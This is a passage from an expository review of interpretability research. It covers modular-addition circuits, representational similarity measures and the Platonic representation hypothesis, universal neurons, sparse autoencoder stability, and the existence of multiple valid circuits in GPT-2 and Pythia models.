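As further evidence, Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden activations of their main network. Stander and colleagues could not find such matrices for any representation except the sign. Even recovering them would not settle whether a network multiplies matrices, because the 25 yes-or-no facts about items and places are the entries of the 5 × 5 matrix. A network that computes them all therefore contains the matrix, even if it never multiplied two matrices.

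The choice between the two accounts also affects which networks count as the same. Stander and colleagues found that circuits for one subgroup appeared under different representations in different runs. These would count as different circuits under the matrix account, although they behave identically.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked for a unified account of networks trained on group operations. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) sided with the coset account and extended it to modular addition, where they claim it covers both the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

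The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if no two of several moduli share a factor greater than 1, a whole number smaller than their product is determined by its remainders modulo each of them. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers in that range with a given remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

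This cannot work exactly modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers to which a neuron responds almost equally. Suppose a neuron has frequency 15 and its response to a peaks at a = 20. Changing a by 4 shifts the angle by 15 × 4 = 60 steps of 6.1°, which is one full turn plus one step. At 16 and 24, the response is still 0.994 of its peak, and at 12 and 28 it is 0.977. At 19 and 21, it is about zero. The approximate coset around 20 consists of numbers reached from 20 in steps of 4.

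The step is 20 for frequency 3 and 7 for frequency 17. For the sum 20 + 50, the answer 11 scores only slightly higher than 7 and 15 at frequency 15, than 31 and 50 at frequency 3, and than 4 and 18 at frequency 17. Only 11 scores close to the maximum at all three, so the frequencies together narrow down the answer, much as the remainders do in the exact theorem.

McCracken and colleagues also predicted how many frequencies a network needs to score the right answer well above the wrong ones. If the frequencies are random, a number that grows with the logarithm of the modulus is enough. The networks they trained followed this pattern for moduli up to several thousand, except for feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every possible frequency. The researchers do not know why adding an embedding or a second layer changes this.

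In their main test, they fitted every neuron with a sine wave in each input and replaced the neuron with the fit. They did this for feed-forward networks with one to four layers, using ten seeds for each of many training settings. In a large share of the settings, all ten networks stayed perfectly accurate. For the later layers of transformers, the fit needed an extra term that depends directly on a + b.

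The sine waves may also explain the curves that Zhong and colleagues could not classify. McCracken and colleagues found that a plot shows a circle when both axes come from the same frequency and a more complicated curve when they come from different ones. At least some of the "non-circular" embeddings may therefore be circles plotted on axes from different frequencies.

They also dispute the first step of the matrix account. In some of their networks, about 5 per cent of the embedding weights were outside the range −1 to 1, which is impossible for entries of a rotation matrix. They suggest that the embeddings instead hold scaled projections of rotation matrices.

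### The shape of the first layer

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock does not occur naturally. They examined the inputs to all first-layer neurons with the same frequency, for each of the 3,481 possible sums. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the points representing these inputs would form a circle, with sums that have the same answer at the same point. If attention had only added the embeddings, the points would fill a disc.

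The points formed a disc for both kinds of transformer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the original Models A and B, published by Zhong and colleagues, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in each. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks. A feed-forward network that receives the two embeddings side by side produced a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. Adding the first two coordinates of the torus to the last two gives the disc, so they regard all these networks as versions of one solution.

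Some of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own measurements point the other way. They recalculated gradient symmetricity for every combination of inputs and answer and compared its distribution between the two kinds of transformer, using a statistic that is near zero for identical distributions. The statistic was 0.78, which they label a very strong difference, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Neither measure separates every pair of networks, but the networks with ordinary attention clearly differ from the others. A few first-layer neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also respond directly to a + b. The researchers attribute this to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity, so these networks seem to do a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

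All five researchers who developed the Chinese remainder account also worked on this study, so it is not independent confirmation. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes two-dimensional circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That supports the first step of the shared account but does not distinguish between the Clock and the Pizza, because both start from circles.

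### What the abstract description predicts

Zhong and colleagues concluded in 2023 that Models A and B used different algorithms, but in 2025 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the models used the same one. The first group compared gradients and the pattern of the logits, and the second compared the shape of the first layer's inputs. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because they concern different levels of description.

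A more abstract description will fit more networks, so it matters whether it still predicts anything about them. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem predicts that researchers can replace first-layer neurons with sine waves without losing accuracy, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed in many networks. It also predicts that a network left with only frequency 15 would mostly confuse answers that are 4 apart, whether it had ordinary or fixed attention.

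However, much of this comes from the claim that the neurons are sinusoidal. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Once we know the neurons are sinusoidal, calling their active inputs approximate cosets adds little that an experiment could contradict.

In the experiment with isolated circles, Model A failed at particular differences between the two numbers and Model B did not. The distinction between Clock and Pizza predicts this result, but the abstract description also cannot, because it applies equally to both models. Similarly, in the dispute over S₅, only the more detailed account of how the neurons reach their totals predicted the effect of replacing the ReLU.

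Someone who knew only that a new network carries out the approximate Chinese remainder theorem could expect sinusoidal neurons and, if the embedding is trainable, a handful of frequencies. They would still have to examine the network to find out which frequencies it uses, and test it on pairs of opposite numbers to see whether it performs worse on them.

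## Representations and features compared across networks

Researchers can examine each neuron in a network that does modular addition, but a language model is too large for that. To compare large networks, they usually measure how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in activation space or look for individual features that occur in both.

### Two measures of similarity

Suppose a researcher runs m inputs through two networks, f and g, and records one activation vector per input at a chosen layer of each. The vectors may differ in length and their coordinates don't correspond, so comparing them directly would be meaningless. The researcher can still compare relations between inputs, such as whether the vector for a dog is closer to the vector for a wolf than to the vector for a car in both networks.

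Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. Subtract each network's average vector from all its vectors, and let K_f(i, j) be the dot product of f's vectors for inputs i and j. Then

CKA = Σ K_f(i, j)·K_g(i, j) / √(Σ K_f(i, j)² · Σ K_g(i, j)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The value lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the two tables of dot products are proportional. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling one network's activations leaves CKA unchanged. These are the changes in the similarity group that Yao and colleagues described. Stretching the activations along one direction does change CKA. For example, one linear map turns the internal state of network A for |x| into that of network C, if the skip value counts, but on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 their CKA is 0.96.

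Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are close together. If N_f(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in network f, then

overlap = (1/mk) Σᵢ |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)|.

This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, and it ignores how the network arranges everything beyond the k closest inputs.

The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose three networks, P, Q and R, each represent eight pictures by a single number:

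| Network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | dog | wolf | cat | lion | car | van | ship | boat |
| Q | dog | cat | wolf | lion | car | ship | van | boat |
| R | dog | wolf | car | van | cat | lion | ship | boat |

When each representation has one number per input, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. P and Q have a CKA of 0.98 because both put the animals far from the vehicles. Their overlap at k = 1 is zero, though, because no picture has the same nearest neighbour in both. P and R have an overlap of 1 but a CKA of 0.09.

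### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as networks see only images and texts.

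Their first test covered 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks and measured the neighbour overlap within each group. The strong models resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

The second test compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then checked how many neighbours each image shared with its caption. Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better. The overlap reached only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, while random pairing of the 1,024 images and captions would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with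 major differences still to explain. More detailed captions raised the score.

Huh and colleagues suggested several possible causes of convergence between networks' representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer to choose from, which amounts to claiming that the Rashomon set shrinks. Larger models should also come closer to the best representation, if there is one. But a larger model can fit the same data in more ways, so Huh and colleagues added that deep networks favour simple solutions and that this bias grows with size. Their comparisons do not separate these causes, since larger models usually train on more data too.

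For one kind of training they derived what the networks would converge to. Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In an idealised world of discrete events, the best representation h satisfies

h(a)·h(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. If each event has a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.6. The ratio depends on the events and not on how anyone observes them. A network trained on images and one trained on texts would therefore have the same distances between events, and their CKA would be 1.

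The derivation assumes that every observation identifies its event exactly. Real captions leave out most of an image, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask what image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. The formula partly answers this objection by specifying dot products that a network could have, but it holds only in the derivation's idealised world.

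### How much similarity is due to chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that wider networks have more pairs of coordinates, and in a finite sample even unrelated coordinates have some correlation by chance. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel.

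*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA after random pairing as √(r_f·r_g)/(m − 1), where m is the number of inputs and r_f and r_g are the two networks' effective numbers of dimensions. If both networks have 200 effective dimensions and m is 1,024, unrelated representations have an average CKA of about 0.20. The neighbour overlap expected by chance is k/(m − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared. This is about 0.01 for k = 10 and does not depend on the networks' width.

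The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. If each pair of unrelated layers had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing some threshold, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of 100 pairs passed. Neighbouring layers are not independent, which reduces the effect, but a deeper network still provides more chances of a high score.

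Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that each image has a random caption, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show which scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time, an observed score s becomes

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

With τ = 0.20, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.125 and a raw score of 0.18 becomes zero.

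Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no alignment after the correction, so the models matched on which inputs were close but not on how close they were. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Networks with the same distances between inputs also have the same neighbours, but networks P and R show that the reverse does not hold.

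### Why the 2026 studies disagree

CKA takes in the whole arrangement of inputs and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores the sizes of the distances. It compares the networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Two networks score highly if their trees link the same pairs of inputs, whatever the lengths of the links.

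On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap generally rose with model size even after the correction for chance, and closely tracked neighbour overlap. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. As they increased this penalty, the rise with model size flattened for both neighbours and trees. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

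Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the tree links that the vision and language models shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of local agreement. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but no increase with model size has been established.

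Shi and colleagues also question the finding that global convergence disappears. The correction for the best pair of layers depends mainly on the layer with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layer that gave the best score. In the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction after the correction in all four model families they tested. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to reach statistical significance. In the BLOOMZ family, the mid-depth trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed when plain normalisation replaced Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, which clips extreme activations. The surviving evidence for local convergence therefore also depends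 on how researchers prepare the activations.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reported that neighbour overlap also falls sharply when the test set grows and k stays the same. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. With more images, the ten nearest neighbours of each image are much closer to it, so the test is more demanding. The first score is about 2.3 times the level expected by chance and the second about 14 times, so the fall doesn't show that the models have less in common than the smaller test suggested.

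Shi and colleagues conclude that the studies' findings differed, even though they examined largely the same models, because some used stricter criteria than others. Whether global convergence occurs remains open.

### What independent runs agree on

Most of these comparisons involve different models. Shi and colleagues compared independent runs of one recipe, using 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. The results were more encouraging in one respect, because the models' neighbour overlap hardly changed as the test set grew.

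Two training runs can still end with the same outputs but different distances, as the |x| networks did, because later weights can undo an invertible linear change to a representation.

Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs met their criteria for neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size, nor did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples onwards. Weight decay removed the influence of the initial weights, as it did for the linear model with two equal inputs.

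Larger networks did not follow the theory as closely. Shi and colleagues had predicted that neighbour agreement would be unreliable without weight decay in networks trained on 250,000 images, but all 96 pairs agreed. The autoencoder results prove that more data does not always make representations converge, but they do not show how often it fails to do so in practice.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

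Two networks can arrange their representations similarly without having similar neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed. They correlated the activations of each neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens.

With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also matched each neuron against random mixtures of the other model's neurons. They subtracted this baseline from the neuron's best correlation in each of the four models, averaged the four differences to get its excess correlation, and called the neuron universal if this was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.80 and whose baseline averages 0.25 has an excess correlation of 0.55, so it counts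 as universal.

In GPT-2 medium, about 1.3 per cent of neurons qualified (1,253 of 98,304). The share was similar in a small Pythia model. It was 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small, which surprised the researchers. They acknowledged that they had no principled way to choose the threshold. Li and colleagues had found matches for most neurons in the first two layers of their vision networks, but they did not subtract a baseline.

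The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some respond mainly to a particular letter, to the token after a comma, or to medical text. Others have a recognisable effect on later computations. One lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Some raise or lower the model's certainty in its prediction, and others can effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token.

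Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that ablating universal neurons in five GPT-2 small models significantly affected the models' predictions. They also compared the models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps and found that most universal neurons persisted, particularly in deeper layers.

The models may share more than 1 to 5 per cent of their features, because comparing single neurons can miss features they have in common. If one model represents "medical text" with a single neuron and another spreads it over twenty, no single neuron in the second will match well. Finding such a feature requires a method that looks for directions in activation space.

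### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the usual method for this. Such an autoencoder rewrites a model's activation vector h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

where b is a constant vector, the directions dᵢ form a fixed dictionary, and the strengths zᵢ are never negative. The dictionary typically has many more entries than h has coordinates, but for any one input almost all the strengths are zero. An encoder computes the strengths from h. Training minimises

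‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ),

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The top-k version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that comparing networks in this way adds an assumption to the Platonic hypothesis, namely that the shared representation is itself sparse.

Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on two small transformers with different seeds. The features from the two models were mostly similar and resembled each other more than they resembled their own model's neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models by their correlation and compared how the directions of the paired features were arranged in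 each model. The arrangements were more alike than those of randomly paired features.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared models using the strengths z instead of the original activations. This usually increased the alignment between image and text models. They suggest that an input has the same few attributes in every model, but that each model represents them with its own directions and weights. Two inputs that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every good model, although the distances could differ. This fits what Gröger and colleagues found.

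Alignment between language models and text-embedding models was higher for common words than for rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to noise from limited data. Fehlauer and colleagues had found the same pattern in the predictions of independent runs.

### Retraining the autoencoder

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's initial weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were common to different seeds. They found this seed dependence in three language models and with several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable than top-k ones.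 Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

For example, suppose a model has separate directions for red, blue, square and circle, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, and represents a red square as the sum of the red and square directions. One dictionary of four features contains these four directions, and two are active for every input. Another contains "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", and one is active for every input. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. With the top-k rule and k = 2, both have zero loss, so which one is learned depends only on chance. With the penalty, the second dictionary has the lower loss even though the model represents colour and shape separately, because the penalty for a red square is 1.41 with one combined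 feature and 2 with two separate ones.

The dictionaries thus have a Rashomon set of their own, which makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Suppose autoencoders trained on two language models share 27 per cent of their features. This would be strong evidence that the models differ if two autoencoders trained on the same model share 90 per cent, but weak evidence if they share only 30 per cent. Any comparison between models therefore needs a baseline comparison within each model, much as the Congruity procedure compares each network with its own variants.

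Seed dependence mainly weakens negative results, since it lowers the measured overlap. The positive results of Bricken and Lan are less affected. But as with neurons, a high correlation does not prove that two features represent the same property.

Song and colleagues (2025) replied in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the instability is not inevitable. They paired the features of autoencoders trained with different seeds on language-model activations and reached an average similarity of 0.80 with a well-chosen top-k design. This average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's share of common features. For example, if half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Their result does show that part of the disagreement between seeds comes from choices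 that researchers can improve. But a consistent dictionary can still be wrong. In the example with colours and shapes, the penalty would consistently favour the incorrect combined features.

### Dictionaries trained on several models

Researchers can avoid matching two dictionaries afterwards by training one dictionary on both models. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) introduced such a design at Anthropic under the name crosscoder. It computes a single set of strengths from both models' activations, then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own directions:

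h_f ≈ b_f + Σ zᵢdᵢ(f), h_g ≈ b_g + Σ zᵢdᵢ(g).

Feature i has the same strength in both models by construction. If dᵢ(f) is long and dᵢ(g) is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in f. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained a similar shared dictionary on several vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*.

The lengths of the directions can be misleading about which model has a feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a Gemma 2 language model with its chat version and found that the sparsity penalty could make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the original model also had it. A variant of the top-k rule reduced the problem. The two models share most of their training, so comparing them was easier than comparing models from two independent training runs.

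A joint dictionary can also overstate what two models have in common. Suppose model f represents colour and shape separately, as before, and model g has one direction for each of the four combinations. A dictionary of combinations reconstructs both models perfectly. A dictionary of separate colours and shapes does not fit g, because g's four vectors are not sums of a colour vector and a shape vector. The joint dictionary would therefore contain four shared features, although f has no separate direction for any of them. A joint dictionary also still depends on its random seed, so researchers have to retrain it to find out which shared features recur.

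### From similar geometry to shared computation

High similarity between whole representations does not show that two networks have the same features. At Huh and colleagues' best score, more than eight in ten neighbours still differ, so the features could differ substantially too. Two representations can have a CKA of 1 and still differ by any rotation, which can turn a feature that occupies one neuron into a direction spread over hundreds.

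Two networks can also represent the same features and still score low on similarity measures. Suppose both represent colour and shape, each as a single coordinate equal to 1 or −1, but the first network multiplies colour by 10 and the second multiplies shape by 10. Across the four combinations of colour and shape, their CKA is 0.02. The nearest neighbour of a red square is a red circle in the first network and a blue square in the second, so the nearest-neighbour overlap at k = 1 is zero. A linear probe could still read either feature from either network.

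Features that match closely can still play different roles. Zhong and colleagues studied two networks that perform modular addition. Both placed the numbers on circles, but isolating one circle caused a different pattern of errors in each network.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use an older problem from philosophy to make the related point that correlation alone cannot determine what a state represents. A state that occurs whenever a system sees a dog also occurs with a certain pattern of light, and a horse in poor light may produce it too. On the theories they favour, what the state represents depends on how later parts of the system use it. Measures of similarity do not examine that use, so Landau and Keren recommend mechanistic analysis.

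A matching feature is still useful to the second of the two teams with language models. If the first team has found a direction for "this name has occurred before", and the second model has a direction that is active on the same tokens, the second team knows that the information is available at that layer. To find out whether its model uses the information to choose "Tom", the team has to change the activation along that direction and see which attention heads' outputs change.

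## Several valid circuits within one network

Suppose the two teams with language models each search for the circuit that chooses "Tom", and the searches return different circuits. This result shows a difference between the models only if each model has just one circuit that a search could return. If a single network contains several circuits that pass the usual tests, searches could return different circuits even from two networks that work the same way. Researchers therefore need to know how much circuits from one network vary before they compare circuits between networks. The same problem arises for features, because retraining a sparse autoencoder on one model can produce different features.

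### How a search finds a circuit

Much of the evidence that one network can contain several valid circuits comes from indirect object identification, a task Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model must complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Anna handed the keys to" with "Tom". Researchers usually include prompts with the first two names swapped ("After Tom and Anna left the office, Anna handed the keys to"), so the model can't succeed by always choosing the second name. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

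Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Automated methods start from the computation graph, whose nodes are the embedded text, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the final output. Because all components communicate through the residual stream, an edge runs from each node to every later one. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so they have no edges between them. In GPT-2 small, with layers numbered from 0, a head in layer ℓ can read from 1 + 13ℓ earlier nodes. If each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, the heads account for 31,320 edges across the twelve layers. The feed-forward layers add 1,014 and the output adds 157, for a total of 32,491.

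The search looks for a small subset of these edges that preserves the behaviour when zeros or values from an altered prompt replace the values on all the other edges. ACDC, a method from 2023, works backwards from the output. It tests each edge in turn and removes it if the output probabilities change by less than a threshold without it. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keep the highest-scoring edges. A third group trains a mask, which gives each edge a number that determines whether the edge is on. Gradient descent changes these numbers while the network's weights stay fixed.

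Researchers then score the circuit by its size and its faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the average lead of the right answer's score over the wrong one's, C is the circuit, G is the full network and ∅ is the network with all its edges overwritten. Many studies also remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the network fails.

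The choice of score affects how many circuits pass. Suppose heads P and Q each add 3 to Tom's lead over Anna and nothing else affects it, so the full lead is 6. Either head alone always gives the right answer but has a faithfulness of only 0.5. A search for the smallest circuit with perfect accuracy can return either head, while a search that requires a faithfulness of 0.8 must keep both. ACDC, if its threshold allows the first removal, will drop whichever head it tests first and then keep the other.

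Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found both effects in GPT-2 small. The order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer has no meaning for the model, but changing it produced circuits that averaged 353 edges and had only 174 in common. They also compared two versions of a mask-training method. One rewarded only the choice between the two names, and its least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6 per cent (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). The other rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every token, and its lowest overlap was 34 per cent. They suggest that this stricter version keeps edges that serve the rest of the vocabulary rather than the task, but it also leaves fewer circuits to choose from.

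### Enumerating every explanation

In a very small network, researchers can check every candidate explanation instead of searching for one. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), with small feed-forward networks trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. In their first strategy, they list the circuits that reproduce the function, then the algorithms that could describe each circuit. In their second, they start from possible algorithms and look for parts of the network that correspond causally to the steps.

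Both strategies ran into non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fitted several explanations equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as overwhelming. Multiple circuits had no errors, a single circuit had multiple interpretations, and multiple algorithms matched a single network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

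One circuit can have two interpretations, as in a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Let h₁ be 1 when at least one input is 1, and let h₂ be 1 when both are.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last step could be "h₁ and not h₂" or "h₁ differs from h₂". These rules disagree only when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, which no input produces. An experimenter could force the network into that state. If the output unit subtracts h₂ from h₁ and returns 1 when the result is above 0.5, it will then return 0, which matches the first rule. But the network never reaches this state on its own, so its response there may be irrelevant to how it normally computes the function.

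### Two circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in a real language model. They trained a mask to find one circuit, R, and then trained another with a penalty for reusing its edges,

(1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R,

where E is the set of all edges, l_e is the adjustable number for edge e, and σ(l_e) rises from 0 towards 1 as the edge becomes more likely to stay on. The loss also rewarded correct answers, few edges, and failure of the rest of the network without the circuit. All other edges carried zeros, so each circuit had to work alone.

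Two of the resulting circuits solved every indirect-object prompt but overlapped by only 4.1 per cent. They shared about twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes would, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. Their other results suggest that such a low overlap is unusual.

| Pair of circuits | Edges in each | Shared edges | Expected by chance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
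| Different seeds, no penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 | 18.5% |
| With penalty, first two of a run of twenty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 27 | 12.9% |
| With penalty, the pair with 4.1% overlap | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 | 4.1% |

A search that rewards difference can prove that very different circuits exist, but not how different two circuits usually are. Circuits from two ordinary searches shared about eleven times as many edges as expected by chance. Components overlapped more than edges, at 64.2 per cent for the pair in the last row, but each circuit used around 70 per cent of all components, so two random selections of that size would already overlap by about 54 per cent.

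Chen and colleagues then found twenty circuits for the task, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. They take this as evidence against a common core. But adding circuits to the comparison can only shrink the set of shared edges, and twenty random sets of edges, each as large as one of these circuits, would almost certainly have no edge common to all twenty. The number of shared edges also stayed at 11 over the last four circuits. Most importantly, those 11 edges alone kept accuracy above 90 per cent, as one would expect of a common core.

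An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found a three-edge circuit that was 86.7 per cent accurate. It runs from the embedded text to the first feed-forward layer, then to the value input of one head in layer 10, and then to the output.

### Whether the network uses these circuits

Chen and colleagues argue that each of the circuits they found is active in normal operation and supports the task independently. The circuits would therefore differ from the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which are largely inactive until an experimenter ablates the heads that normally copy the name. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

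The removal results do not fit well with two independent circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit of the 4.1 per cent pair, the rest of the network scored 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. The second circuit could not simply take over from the first, either because the 96 shared edges are critical or because the second circuit works only when the other edges carry zeros.

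Training the mask may also create an ability that the full network doesn't use. Choosing which of 32,491 edges to keep so that the answers come out right is a form of training, even with fixed weights. The main experiments do not include a natural control, which is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search found accurate circuits there too, accuracy would not be evidence that the model had learned the mechanism.

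The three-edge circuit illustrates the concern because it lacks the head's query and key inputs. With these set to zero, the head gives every position the same weight, so it averages a contribution from each token and cannot single out a name. Suppose each occurrence of a name changes that name's own score by c and the other name's score by d, and the remaining words favour neither. "Anna" occurs twice and "Tom" once, so Tom's score changes by c + 2d and Anna's by 2c + d, and Tom leads by d − c. If c is below d, the circuit picks the right name, Tom, because it occurs less often. The full network can give positions different weights, so it may solve the task in another way.

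When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. New searches that excluded the edges found no circuit more than 80 per cent accurate on the mixed prompts. When the researchers searched separately for each order of the names, still excluding the edges, they did find accurate circuits, and concluded that the edges are not essential. But these circuits may solve an easier task. When all prompts use the same order, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could copy the name in that position without detecting which name is repeated.

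Their theoretical argument treats a circuit's effect as the sum of its edges' separate effects. A large network has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones should have almost the same sum. The argument guarantees this only if there are more subsets than distinguishable sums. The proof uses a coarse graph with 13 edges per layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows at most 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. With N prompts and one score per prompt, its bound on the number of distinguishable sums is at least 2ᴺ, so the guarantee fails with 156 or more prompts. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit. A finer graph would raise this limit, but the argument would still assume that the edges' effects add up.

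### Different circuits for the same copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits compute different things, using a task in which the model copies a word from earlier text. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with newly sampled words for each run, which gave 75 circuits.

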